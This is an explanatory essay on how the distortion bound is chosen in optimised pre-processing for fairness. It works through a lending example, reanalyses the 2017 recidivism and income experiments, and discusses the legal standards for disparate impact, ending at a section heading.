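# Choosing the distortion bound when data are altered for fairness: methods, effects and legal accountability

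## How optimised pre-processing works and what the distortion bound limits

A lender that builds a model to approve or refuse loans usually trains it on its own past decisions, which may differ by group. Suppose the lender approved 60 of every 100 applicants from group A and 40 of every 100 from group B. A model that accurately reproduces those decisions will also reproduce the gap. Optimised pre-processing is a method for narrowing the gap by editing the data. It solves an optimisation problem to find a randomised rule for altering records, then applies the rule to the past records before the lender trains the model on them. In its original form, it also alters each new applicant's record before the lender runs the model on it. The distortion bound is a number that limits how far a record of any given kind may change on average. The method doesn't set this number, so someone at the lender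 or its software supplier has to choose it and may later have to defend it.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts differential treatment. Deleting it from the data often fails to prevent discrimination because other features carry much of the same information. *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) gives education level and geographic location as examples of such proxies. American mortgage lenders once used location as a proxy on purpose, in a practice known as redlining. They refused loans in zip codes where mostly minority residents lived, without having to look at an applicant's race.

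*Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) introduced optimised pre-processing and also tested the effect of only deleting the protected attribute. Dropping sex from an income dataset reduced the gap substantially, but dropping race from criminal reoffending records left most of the discrimination in place because the remaining features correlated with race. A lender therefore cannot assume that deletion has worked, and according to the paper, it may conceal remaining discrimination.

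Computer scientists distinguish group fairness, which requires similar outcome rates across groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, whatever their group. The two aims can conflict. If the lender equalised its approval rates by approving group B applicants at random, two nearly identical applicants could get different answers for no reason.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. European Union law calls the similar concept indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement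 had much to do with the job, and both excluded black workers disproportionately. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, explains how such a claim now works. The worker first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

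The four-fifths rule has long served as a first screen for disparate impact in hiring. Under it, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The lender's 40% is two-thirds of its 60%, so it would fail the screen, but the guidelines cover employment, not credit.

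### The optimisation problem

Calmon and colleagues describe each record with three symbols. D stands for one or more protected attributes. X stands for the other features relevant to the decision, such as a credit score. Y is the binary outcome, here approval or refusal. The method replaces X and Y with altered versions, X̂ and Ŷ, and leaves D unchanged.

The replacement is random. For each combination of values (d, x, y), the rule sets a probability for each possible replacement. Two refused applicants from group B with the same credit score therefore have the same probabilities, but one's record may stay unchanged while the other's is changed to show a higher score or an approval.

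The optimisation looks for the rule p(X̂, Ŷ | D, X, Y) that makes

Δ( p(X̂, Ŷ), p(X, Y) )

as small as possible, while satisfying two constraints:

| p(Ŷ = y | D = d₁) / p(Ŷ = y | D = d₂) − 1 | ≤ ε, for each outcome y and every pair of groups d₁, d₂

E[ δ((x, y), (X̂, Ŷ)) | D = d, X = x, Y = y ] ≤ c, for every kind of record (d, x, y)

Δ measures how much the altered dataset as a whole differs from the original. If Δ is small, a model fitted to the altered data should still resemble the lender's existing policy when averaged over the groups.

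The discrimination tolerance, ε, is the largest difference in outcome rates allowed between groups, measured as the ratio of their rates minus 1. In the lender's original data this difference is 60/40 − 1 = 0.5, so those data meet the first constraint only if ε is at least 0.5. With ε at 0, the groups would need identical rates. Another version of the constraint compares each group with a target rate instead of with the other groups. When D contains several attributes, such as race and sex, the tolerance applies to every combination of them, which is stricter than the usual legal practice of taking one attribute at a time.

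The distortion measure, δ, assigns a penalty to each possible change of a record, with zero for no change. E stands for the expected value, the average over the random draws that the rule makes for one kind of record. The distortion bound, c, is the highest average penalty allowed. It may be a single number or differ from one kind of record to another, so an implementer can permit larger alterations for one race than for another, as Calmon and colleagues did in one of their tests.

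The optimisation problem is easy to solve once δ, ε and c have been chosen, but choosing them is difficult. The distortion constraint is linear in the probabilities that make up the rule, and for common choices of Δ the whole problem is convex, so standard software finds the best solution without getting stuck at a local optimum. The reported experiments took minutes on a laptop.

Without the distortion constraint, replacing each person's record with a random draw from the whole population would solve the problem perfectly but uselessly. The altered dataset would have the same overall distribution as the original, so Δ would be zero. Every group would have the same approval rate, because nobody's altered outcome would depend on anything about them, so any ε would be satisfied. But an applicant with a long history of repayment might receive the record of a stranger in default. Calmon and colleagues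 call this objectionable from the standpoint of individual fairness, especially for the people whom the model later judges, and give it as the reason the distortion constraint is essential.

As the example also shows, raising c can only enlarge the set of rules to choose from, so a larger c never makes Δ worse or a given ε harder to reach. The bound c is the only part of the problem that represents the individual's interest in keeping an accurate record, and every other part stays the same or improves when c is raised.

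### Reading c and δ together

A value of c can only be interpreted alongside the cost table. If the lender doubles every cost in δ and also doubles c, exactly the same rules remain permissible. Doubling only the costs halves the permitted change, even though c stays the same. A reader who is told only that the distortion bound is 0.5 therefore can't tell how much change was permitted.

If c = 0 for some kind of record, the rule can only make changes with zero distortion to those records. If the implementer assigns a change infinite distortion, the rule can never make that change under any finite c, because even a tiny probability of it would make the average distortion infinite. A very large finite value has nearly the same effect. With a distortion of 10,000 and c = 0.5, the probability of the change can be at most 1 in 20,000.

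In the third setting, the implementer has to class each possible change as acceptable (δ = 0) or unacceptable (δ = 1). The average of δ is then the probability of an unacceptable change, and c caps that probability. This is probably the easiest version to explain to an outsider. With c = 0.05, at most one in twenty records of any given kind may change in an unacceptable way.

In every other case c limits only the average distortion, so rules that change records in very different ways can satisfy the same bound. Suppose the lender sorts credit scores into bands, assigns a distortion of 1 to moving a record up or down by one band and 5 to moving it from the lowest band to the highest, and sets c at 0.5. One permissible rule moves half of the lowest-band records up by one band. Another moves one in ten of them to the highest band and leaves the rest unchanged. Both have an average distortion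 of 0.5. An implementer who wants to exclude the second rule has to do it through δ, by assigning the long jump a prohibitively high distortion, since lowering c would only make the jump rarer.

The constraint is also stricter because it applies separately to every kind of record. This was chosen deliberately over a single average for the whole population, which would allow heavy distortion of rare records, likely those of people with unusual combinations of features. The bound limits the average distortion for even the worst-affected kind of record, but an individual record of that kind can still be distorted by more than the bound.

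The pointwise distortion constraint is only loosely linked to individual fairness, because it compares a person's record with its own altered copy, while individual fairness compares one person with another. Calmon and colleagues say that the constraint promotes individual fairness, and it does rule out replacing people's records wholesale. But two identical applicants can end up with different records because each gets a separate random draw. Two applicants who differ only in D can also face different probabilities of change, and narrowing the gap between groups will often require that. A small c keeps both effects small but does not remove them.

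### When no rule satisfies both constraints

Either constraint can always be met alone, but the two together can make the problem unsolvable. Leaving every record unchanged satisfies any distortion bound, and random replacement satisfies any discrimination tolerance. Suppose the lender wants ε = 0.25 for approvals and allows only one kind of alteration, turning a refusal into an approval for group B, at a cost of 1. Group B's approvals must rise from 40 to 48 in every 100 applicants, since 60/48 = 1.25. That means changing 8 of the 60 refusals, or about 13% of them. With c = 0.10 the rule can change at most 6, so the problem has no solution. Calmon and colleagues had the same problem with real data. In their 2017 preprint, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, they fixed c at 0.25 for the reoffending records and found no solution near ε = 0.2.

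Khodadadian and colleagues analysed this trade-off for a related problem. They reversed the question, fixing a limit on distortion and asking how far discrimination could fall. They also defined distortion differently, as the expected error of the final predictions, averaged over the whole population. They proved that no solution exists below a certain limit. Above it, when the alteration may depend on the protected attribute, the lowest attainable discrimination falls steadily as the limit rises, until it reaches zero. The curve is convex, so successive increases in the limit bring smaller reductions in discrimination. Their proof does not apply directly to limits on the alteration of each kind of record, but if practice follows a similar pattern, the last few points of group parity require altering the most records.

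The order of decisions matters because an implementer who fixes ε first and then finds no solution has to raise c, lower the penalties δ assigns to some changes, or accept a larger gap between the groups. For a given ε and δ, the mathematics sets a minimum for c but no maximum.

### From the training data to a new applicant

In use, the method runs in two stages, with the first four steps below taking place before any new applicant appears.

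1. The lender estimates how often each combination of D, X and Y occurs, normally by counting its own past records.
2. It chooses Δ, δ, ε and c, and a solver returns the random rule as a table of probabilities.
3. It puts every past record through the rule once, drawing a new X̂ and Ŷ and keeping D.
4. It fits an ordinary classifier to the altered records. Any standard type will do, since the method does not depend on the model.
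5. A new applicant arrives with known D and X, and the lender draws an altered X̂ for that person.
6. The classifier makes its prediction from X̂, and also from D if the lender lets the model use it.

Step 5 transforms the applicant's features at apply time, and the model uses only the transformed version. Somebody who applies with a middling credit score may therefore get a decision based on a higher or lower one.

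The step also involves a technical difficulty. The rule from step 2 needs to know Y, and for a new applicant Y is precisely what the lender is trying to predict. Calmon and colleagues resolve this by averaging over the possible outcomes:

p(X̂ | D = d, X = x) = Σ_y p(X̂ | D = d, X = x, Y = y) · p(Y = y | D = d, X = x)

The lender averages the alteration probabilities for an approved applicant with these features and for a refused one, weighting each by the share of past applicants from the same group with the same features who received that decision.

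The distortion bound, c, changes in the same way for new applicants. If c is the same for both outcomes, it stays the same. If it differs, the new applicant's bound is an average of the two values, weighted by how often the lender approved or refused people with the same features and group. For example, if c is 0.5 for past approvals and 0.1 for past refusals, and the lender approved 30% of such people, the bound is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The weights therefore come from the same past decisions that made correction necessary. An applicant from another group with identical features and the same two values of c could face a different bound because the lender had approved that group more often.

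Step 5 requires the lender to know and use each applicant's protected attribute, D, even if the classifier itself never receives it. The paper concedes that a model which depends on D may qualify as disparate treatment, but replies that the model's intent and effect are to reduce disparate impact. If D is withheld from the classifier, the limit that ε sets on the training data no longer automatically applies to the model's decisions. An extra condition restores that limit, but makes the optimisation non-convex and so harder to solve.

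Even when D is available, the fairness guarantee set by ε covers the dataset and not the model's outcomes, as Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) note in *BiMi Sheets*, a collection of standard information sheets on methods for reducing bias. The gap between groups in actual decisions will be close to ε only if the classifier approximates the altered data well and the past records represent future applicants. In the 2017 tests, the classifiers came close to the target but deviated somewhat. The distortion bound is more dependable because it is a property of the rule itself. When c does not vary with the outcome, the bound holds for new applicants even if the lender has misjudged the population they come from.

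### An anchor for ε and none for c

The two numbers also come with different guidance. Calmon and colleagues write that the choice of ε should draw on consultation with domain experts and stakeholders, and on legal considerations such as the four-fifths rule, on which they modelled their ratio. In the preprint, they add that where a field has a clear legal definition of disparate impact, an implementer can translate it into a constraint, and that otherwise the implementer should consult domain experts and stakeholders before using the method in practice.

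The four-fifths rule corresponds to ε = 0.25 for approvals, because if the lowest approval rate is 80% of the highest, the highest is 125% of the lowest. Applying the same ε to refusals is a stricter test. Approval rates of 90% and 80% pass the four-fifths rule, but the corresponding refusal rates of 10% and 20% differ by a factor of two. The researchers who proposed the ratio caution that it may be needlessly restrictive when rates are low.

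The rule's future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines containing it are unconstitutional because they allow for liability for disparate effects regardless of an employer's likely intent, though it acknowledged that they were still in effect. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind its part of the guidelines from January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. An implementer who relies on the rule may soon be citing a convention that its main sponsor has abandoned, but it would still be a public number with a long record of use, which others can look up and dispute.

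The paper names no legal threshold for c, and it mentions consulting stakeholders only about ε. It penalises the most drastic changes heavily to protect individual fairness, which gives some guidance on the shape of δ. But it says only that the penalty values were chosen "for demonstration purposes to be reasonable to our judgment" and that a practitioner can tune them. Where the method reduces accuracy, the paper suggests relaxing the distortion constraint, "as long as this is acceptable to the practitioner". A lender that had to explain an ε of 0.25 could cite a federal guideline, at least for now, but if an applicant asked why c was 0.5 and not 0.2, the lender could offer only its own judgement.

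## A worked lending example: one target, several bounds, different decisions

An invented case shows how much can depend on that judgement. The lender again has 100 past applicants from each group, with the same approval rates, but their records now include one feature, savings, which is either high or low.

| | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high savings | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
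| Group A, low savings | 40 | 15 | 25 | 37.5% |
| Group B, high savings | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Group B, low savings | 60 | 20 | 40 | 33.3% |

As before, the lender allows the rule only to change refusals into approvals, and each change counts as a distortion of 1. Savings therefore stay the same, and c is the highest allowed chance of relabelling a refused record of any given kind. The target is again a 48% approval rate in B, the minimum under the four-fifths rule when A's rate is 60%. Relabelling anyone in A would only raise A's rate, and B's target with it.

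### The smallest feasible bound

Since the rule has to relabel 8 of B's 60 refusals, no solution exists below c = 8/60 = 2/15, or about 0.133. More generally, if p_A and p_B are the original approval rates and t is the target ratio between them,

smallest feasible c = (t × p_A − p_B) / (1 − p_B)

Full parity (t = 1) requires relabelling 20 records, so c must be at least 1/3. Between the two targets, each extra 0.01 on the ratio adds 0.01 to the smallest c. Khodadadian and colleagues found diminishing returns to distortion in their related problem, including when the limit applies separately at each value of the features. The relationship is linear here because every permitted change adds the same distortion and exactly one approval.

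The constraint in Calmon and colleagues' 2017 experiments is stricter than this simple ratio because it covers refusals as well as approvals. With ε = 0.25, B's refusal rate can be at most 50%, which is 1.25 times A's 40%, so the rule has to relabel 10 records instead of 8.

| Target | Records to relabel in B | Smallest feasible c | B's high savers at that c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, approvals only | 8 | 0.133 | 56.7% approved |
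| 2017 constraint, ε = 0.25 | 10 | 0.167 | 58.3% approved |
| 2017 constraint, ε = 0.2 | 12 | 0.2 | 60% approved |
| Full parity | 20 | 0.333 | 66.7% approved |

The rest of the example keeps to the simple ratio and its 8 records.

### Equally good solutions

At c = 2/15 the lender has no further choice. It must relabel both refused high savers and refused low savers in B at the full permitted rate, which changes about 2.7 high savers and 5.3 low savers on average. With a larger c, the lender can relabel one kind at a higher rate than the other. At c = 0.4, all 8 relabelled records can come from the high savers (8 of 20 is exactly 0.4), from the low savers (8 of 40 is 0.2), or from any mixture of the two.

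The optimisation can't rank these solutions. Every solution with 8 changes has the same approval ratio, 48/60 = 0.8. The published 2017 experiments measured the overall change in the data, Δ, by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the share of records with each combination of features and outcome. Relabelling one record lowers one combination's share by 1/200 and raises another's by 1/200, so it adds 1/200 to the distance whoever the applicant was, and eight changes always give 0.04. The result then depends on the solver. One type stops at an extreme solution and another usually returns an intermediate one, and nobody at the lender may notice that other solutions were available.

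A different Δ can break the tie. For the reoffending records, Calmon and colleagues' preprint used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure built from the logarithms of the ratios between old and new frequencies. With this measure, the lending example has a single best solution once c reaches about 0.19, with roughly 3.8 changes among high savers and 4.2 among low savers. Raising c further doesn't change the solution.

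### Forty decisions

The lender trains a model on the altered records. Suppose the model sees both group and savings and approves every applicant whose combination of the two has an approval rate of at least 60% in the altered data. It always approves A's high savers, whose rate is 75%, and always rejects A's low savers. It also always rejects B's low savers, because even with all 8 changes their rate reaches only 46.7%. The choice of bound can therefore change decisions only for B's 40 high savers, whose rate starts at 50%.

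| c | High savers relabelled in B | Their altered approval rate | Does the model approve them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.133 | No solution | – | – |
| 0.133 | 2.7 | 56.7% | No |
| 0.2 | 0 to 4 | 50% to 60% | Only if the solver picks the maximum |
| 0.3 | 0 to 6 | 50% to 65% | Only if the solver picks 4 or more |
| 0.4 or higher | 0 to 8 | 50% to 70% | Only if the solver picks 4 or more |

With the same target, forty people can be approved or refused, depending on c and on how the solver breaks a tie. A larger c makes their approval possible but doesn't guarantee it. With Kullback–Leibler divergence as Δ, they would reach only 59.5%, and the model would refuse them at every feasible c. None of these applicants has a false record when the model assesses them, because the rule doesn't change savings. The bound limits the relabelling of past applicants, which affects decisions about new ones.

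The lender could settle the tie deliberately, using the explicit rule from an older relabelling method called massaging. According to the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), massaging scores the records with a ranking model and relabels those closest to the decision boundary, to limit the loss of accuracy. In the example, B's refused high savers would be relabelled first, and with c at 0.4 all 8 changes could go to them.

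Researchers studying models that perform equally well but decide differently have run into much the same problem. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) derives the probability that a person's prediction flips between equally accurate models, and concludes that developers should deliberately look for the fair ones. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) considers which principle might guide such a choice, and suggests that someone who gives priority to the worst-off may want the equally useful allocation that favours them. The lender would have to be careful about whether it applied that principle to the records or to the final decisions. If it favoured the worst-off records, it would relabel B's low savers, who had the lowest approval rate, and the model would then approve nobody in B. If it compared the final decisions, it would relabel the high savers.

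The counts above are averages over the rule's random draws, and with only 20 refused high savers in B, the number relabelled varies widely between runs. At c = 2/15, high savers in B reach 60% or more in about 27% of runs. A rule that aims for exactly 60% at c = 0.2 gets them there in only about 59%. With a hundred times as many records in the same proportions, the 27% would fall almost to zero, but the rule aiming for exactly 60% would still miss about half the time. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes the general problem that, because a cut-off is discontinuous, a small error in an estimate can flip the decisions near it.

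### Fair data and an unfair model

At c = 2/15 the altered data pass the four-fifths rule, with approval rates of 60% and 48%. The model trained on them approves 60 of A's applicants and none of B's.

In A, the model's differences from the altered records cancel out, because it approves 15 high savers whom the lender had refused and refuses 15 low savers whom the lender had approved. In B, every difference is a refusal, so the model approves 48 fewer applicants than the altered records do. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, proved that bias in the classifier itself can make a model's predictions discriminatory even when all discrimination has been removed from the training data. They also concluded that a method can guarantee non-discriminatory predictions only if it modifies nothing but the outcome labels. The rule in the example changes only the labels,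 so that restriction is not enough by itself.

If the data were left unaltered, the model would also widen the gap from 60 versus 40 to 60 versus 0. These numbers are contrived, but real classifiers can widen a gap too. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) reports an experiment with logistic regression, naive Bayes and a decision tree trained on discriminatory data, in which a classifier trained without protective measures amplified the discrimination.

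This is consistent with Calmon and colleagues' guarantee. They assumed that the model reproduces the approval probabilities in the altered data, and in their tests they measured discrimination by averaging the classifier's scores within each group. The lender's model meets the guarantee on that measure. If it scores each applicant with the approval rate for their group and savings level, the average is 60% in A and 48% in B. The gap appears when the lender turns scores into decisions. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes this point for full equality, where two groups with the same average score can still have different approval rates after a cut-off. The lender could keep the guarantee by approving each of B's high savers at random with a probability of 56.7%, but then identical applicants would get different decisions.

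Raising c doesn't close the gap. If the solver happens to favour B's high savers, the model approves 40 of B's applicants and 60 of A's. The ratio is 0.67, the same as the lender started with, and still fails the four-fifths rule.

Suppose the lender sets a stricter target of full parity, with c at 0.5. The rule has to relabel 20 records, and one of the equally good solutions takes them all from B's low savers. Their approval rate rises from 33.3% to 66.7%, while the high savers' rate stays at 50%. The model then approves B's 60 low savers and refuses its 40 high savers. Both groups have an approval rate of 60%, but within B the lender is lending to the wrong people. In this example, a tighter bound of 1/3 prevents this and so protects individuals, because the rule has to spread the changes evenly.

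### A model that cannot see the group

These results depend on the model treating B's high savers as a separate category. A lender may have legal reasons to withhold group membership from the model, which then treats the high savers of both groups as one category. Before any change, the lender had approved 65 of those 100 people, which is above the cut-off. The low savers' approval rate in the data starts at 35% and reaches at most 43%, which is below it. The model therefore approves all high savers and refuses all low savers at every c, so the forty decisions no longer depend on the bound. The groups' approval rates are 60% and 40% whether or not the lender alters any data.

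The preprint's extra condition for this situation requires the altered approval rate to depend only on the features, which here means it must be the same for both groups at each savings level. Since the rule can't lower the 75% rate of A's high savers, it has to raise the rate of B's from 50% to 75% by relabelling half of B's refused high savers. The smallest feasible c rises from 0.133 to 0.5, but the decisions still don't change because the model was already approving these people.

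The groups still differ in savings. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) prove that no function of the features can be more strongly correlated with the group than the features themselves, on a measure that is zero only when the two are independent. So if savings had the same distribution in A and B, a model using only savings would approve both groups at the same rate, whatever the cut-off. Making the distributions match would require altering savings records, which this lender has prohibited. Sohn, Lin and Song also argue that making the features independent of the group can sacrifice more accuracy than fair predictions require.

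The result also depends on the cut-off. At 50% the group-aware model would approve B's high savers at every c, and above 70% it would never approve them. The bound matters only between these cut-offs, and whoever sets it may not know what the cut-off will be. Sohn and colleagues study the case in which a data manager alters a dataset and passes it to others, who train models of their own choosing. They derive conditions under which those models also become fairer, and knew of no earlier work on when altered data remain effective for models other than the one the data were prepared for.

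## The 2017 recidivism and income experiments: where the published bounds came from

The lending example has one feature and allows one kind of change, but real records have more of both. Calmon and colleagues tested their method in 2017 on two datasets, one on criminal reoffending and one on income, and had to assign penalties to many kinds of alteration before they could set a bound. They did this work for the April preprint and again for the paper they presented at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December, changing most of the settings in between.

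| | Reoffending, preprint | Reoffending, published paper | Income, preprint | Income, published paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | about 5,000 | 7,214 | – | 32,561 |
| Protected attributes | race and sex | race | race and sex | sex |
| Discrimination tolerance ε | a range of values, then 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| ε compares each group with | every other group | every other group | the overall rate | every other group |
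| Distortion bound c | 0.25 for the range, then 0.5 | 0.4 for African-American and 0.3 for white defendants | 0.1, 0.05 and 0 for three kinds of change | 0.1, 0.05 and 0 for three kinds of change |

The published paper uses one protected attribute per dataset because the rival method in its comparison could handle only two groups.

### Pricing changes to a criminal record

The reoffending records come from ProPublica, a news organisation that collected them in 2016 to investigate COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Calmon and colleagues used the records but took no position in the dispute about the score. Each record lists the charge (felony or misdemeanour), the number of prior crimes (none, one to three, or more than three), an age category (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45) and whether the person reoffended.

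Reoffending is something a person does, whereas the lender's approvals and refusals were its own decisions and may have been unfair. Relabelling a reoffender therefore makes the record wrong about what that person did, at least as far as the data show.

The preprint sets these penalties:

| Change | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Age or prior crimes, to an adjacent category | 1 |
| Charge, from felony to misdemeanour or back | 2 |
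| From "reoffended" to "did not reoffend" | 2 |
| Age or prior crimes, by more than one category | 10,000 |
| From "did not reoffend" to "reoffended" | 10,000 |

The total distortion is the sum of the squared penalties on the features, so a change of charge adds 4. Setting penalties for each attribute separately saves a great deal of work. These data have 36 combinations of features and outcome, and the authors needed only five judgements to cover all 1,260 possible changes from one combination to another.

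They justified the two prohibitive penalties as protecting individual fairness. They justified the penalties of 1 and 2 only by their own judgement, although these determine most of what the rule can do. Age has three categories, so moving a record to the adjacent one can change a 24-year-old into a 45-year-old. The penalties on features are also the same in both directions. Giving a first-time offender a history of one to three crimes carries a penalty of 1, the same as erasing such a history. At c = 0.5, the rule could make either change to half the records of a given kind.

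### The preprint's results on reoffending

Calmon and colleagues first held c at 0.25 and varied ε from about 0.2, where solutions ran out, to 0.59, above which the unaltered data already met the constraint. They then moved to c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 for the remaining tests, with these results:

| Group | Recorded reoffending before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
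| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

White women have the lowest reoffending rate, and the rule can hardly raise it because it may almost never turn a non-reoffender into a reoffender. With ε = 0.1, no group may exceed 1.1 times that rate, which sets a ceiling of 40.4%. The two groups of men end at the same rate because the optimisation lowers both exactly to that ceiling. Nearly all the adjustment therefore falls on the records of African-American men, and the altered dataset contains less reoffending than the original. A model that reproduced the altered dataset faithfully would underestimate reoffending as ProPublica recorded it.

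According to the preprint, for African-American men under 25 who had reoffended, the rule's most likely alteration was to remove the reoffending from the record, and the next most likely was to change the age category to 25 to 45. The rule made the same alterations to the records of young white men who had reoffended, but with lower probabilities. It barely changed white women's records of reoffending.

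However, the reoffending rate rose as a side effect among white men aged 25 to 45 with one to three prior crimes. The rule had relabelled practically nobody as a reoffender, so the increase had to come from changes to the features, such as reoffenders moving into that age category from a younger one. A model trained on the altered data could then rate a real man in this group as a higher risk than a model trained on the original data would. The distortion bound doesn't capture this harm, because a man's own record can stay unchanged while the records around it change.

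### The penalties and the results do not match

The preprint's numbers can't all be right. Since the rule never changes anyone's race or sex, it can lower the rate for African-American men only by relabelling some of their reoffenders. Lowering it from 59.3% to 40.4% means relabelling about 32% of them (18.9/59.3). But if each relabelling counts as a distortion of 2, c = 0.5 allows at most 25% to be relabelled, and the rate could fall no lower than 44.5%.

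The infeasibility result provides a second check. African-American men have the highest rate and white women the lowest, so if k is the cost of relabelling a reoffender, the smallest attainable tolerance is

smallest ε = (0.593 / 0.367) × (1 − c/k) − 1

or zero, if c is large enough for the rates to meet.

| Cost of relabelling (k) | Smallest ε at c = 0.25 | Smallest ε at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0 |
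| 2 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Calmon and colleagues reported finding no solutions below about 0.2 with the smaller bound, but they found one at 0.1 with the larger. Only a penalty of 1 is consistent with both results. The table includes a penalty of 4 because the preprint is not entirely clear about whether the squaring also applies to the outcome. If it does, the mismatch is worse, but a penalty of 1 stays the same when squared.

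The fit isn't perfect. By the same rates, the unaltered data should meet the constraint only when ε is at least 0.62, slightly above the reported 0.59. That difference is small enough to be an error in reading the curve, which is almost flat at that end. The difference between a cost of 1 and a cost of 2 is much too large to be a reading error.

So the printed penalty is probably wrong, or else the bounds used were about twice the printed ones. The results fit both explanations, because the amount of relabelling depends only on c divided by the cost. The published paper repeats the penalty of 2. IBM's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.preprocessing.optim_preproc* (2018), a module based on the authors' released code, doesn't settle the matter either, because the user supplies the distortion function and the bounds. The answer should be in the cost function that the authors ran on the reoffending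 data.

Because of this error, a reader who relies on the printed settings would conclude that the rule could relabel at most a quarter of reoffenders of any given kind as non-reoffenders, when it could apparently relabel half.

The formula also suggests where the bound of 0.5 came from. With a relabelling cost of 1, ε = 0.1 requires c to be at least 0.32, so a bound of 0.25 was too low. The preprint gives no reason for doubling it, but if the authors had already settled on ε = 0.1, they had to raise c.

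*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a processing error in the data behind all these figures. When ProPublica built its files on reoffending within two years, it applied a two-year cut-off to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had, which would tend to inflate the reoffending rates. The formula uses only the ratio between two groups' rates, so the error would change the smallest workable bound only if it inflated one group's rate by a larger factor than the other's.

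### Separate bounds for black and white defendants

In the published paper, Calmon and colleagues kept the penalties for the reoffending data and set c at 0.4 for African-American defendants and 0.3 for white defendants. With the printed penalty of 2, the rule could change the records of up to 20% of African-American reoffenders of any given kind, and up to 15% of white ones, to show no reoffence. It could move up to 40% of African-American records and 30% of white records to an adjacent category of age or prior crimes. Black and white new defendants with identical histories also face different limits on how much the rule may alter their features before the model assesses them, and the alteration need not be in their favour.

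The paper gives no specific reason for the two values. A possible mathematical reason is that only the bound for African-American defendants affects how far the gap can close. The rule can hardly raise the white reoffending rate, and lowering it would make the target harder to reach, so the gap can narrow only by relabelling African-American reoffenders. The white bound could be zero without changing the smallest attainable ε. An implementer who wants to alter as little as possible might therefore give the larger allowance only to the group whose records have to change. That is a coherent argument for different bounds, but setting them this way uses race explicitly, which carries legal risks in the United States.

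The main text of the published paper gives no reoffending rates by race, so its arithmetic can't be checked in the same way. At a cost of 2, the rule can meet ε = 0.05 only if the African-American rate starts at no more than 1.05/0.8, or about 1.31, times the white rate. At a cost of 1, the limit is 1.75. In the preprint, the ratio was 1.38 among men and 1.07 among women, so the ratio for both sexes together could be above or below 1.31.

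### Income records: some changes cost nothing

The income data come from the Adult dataset, an extract of US census records that researchers often use for testing. The features are age in decades and education in years, and the outcome is whether the person has a high income. The preprint suggests that the data can serve as a simplified stand-in for financial decisions such as credit approval.

Here Calmon and colleagues sorted changes into kinds and capped the probability of each:

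| Kind of change | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| Income lowered, age unchanged, education unchanged or raised by one year | 0.1 |
| Age changed by a decade, education unchanged or raised by one year | 0.05 |
| Age changed by more than a decade, or education lowered at all or raised by more than one year | 0 |

These caps are easier for an outsider to understand than an average of penalties. Under them, the rule may lower the recorded income of at most one person in ten of a given kind while leaving their age unchanged.

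The distortion bound does not limit any other change. The rule can change a person's recorded income from low to high as long as their age stays the same, and it can add a year of education at the same time. In the published experiment, it could therefore always close the gap between men and women by raising women's recorded incomes, even if all three caps were zero, so the bound does not affect whether a solution exists. Only the separate aim of keeping the overall dataset close to the original limits how many women's incomes the rule raises.

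In the reoffending data, by contrast, changing a reoffender's record to show no reoffence uses up part of the distortion allowance, even though this also helps the person concerned, at least on paper. The paper doesn't explain why a false but favourable record counts as distortion in one case and not in the other. Either choice is defensible, because favourable errors needn't count if the bound exists to protect people from harm, but must count if it exists to keep records accurate. An implementer has to choose between these purposes when writing the cost table.

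The same three probabilities also allow different total amounts of change in the two versions. In the preprint, Calmon and colleagues scored the three kinds of change 1, 2 and 3 and applied the caps at successive cut-offs. Read literally, the cap of 0.1 then covers all penalised changes together. The published paper applies the caps separately, so the rule could lower the income in 10% of records of a given kind and change the age in another 5%.

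With ε = 0.15, the preprint's transformation raised the share of women with high incomes, most of all among well-educated older women and younger women with only eight years of education. It lowered the share of men with high incomes by much smaller amounts and slightly raised the share of minorities with high incomes. The overall change in the data, Δ, was only 0.014 on a measure equal to twice the total variation distance. But Δ pools all the groups, so an increase for women and a decrease for men of the same age and education can cancel out. A small Δ therefore doesn't show that few records changed. Less of this cancelling could occur in the reoffending data, because the rule could lower outcomes but almost never raise them.

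### The cost in accuracy

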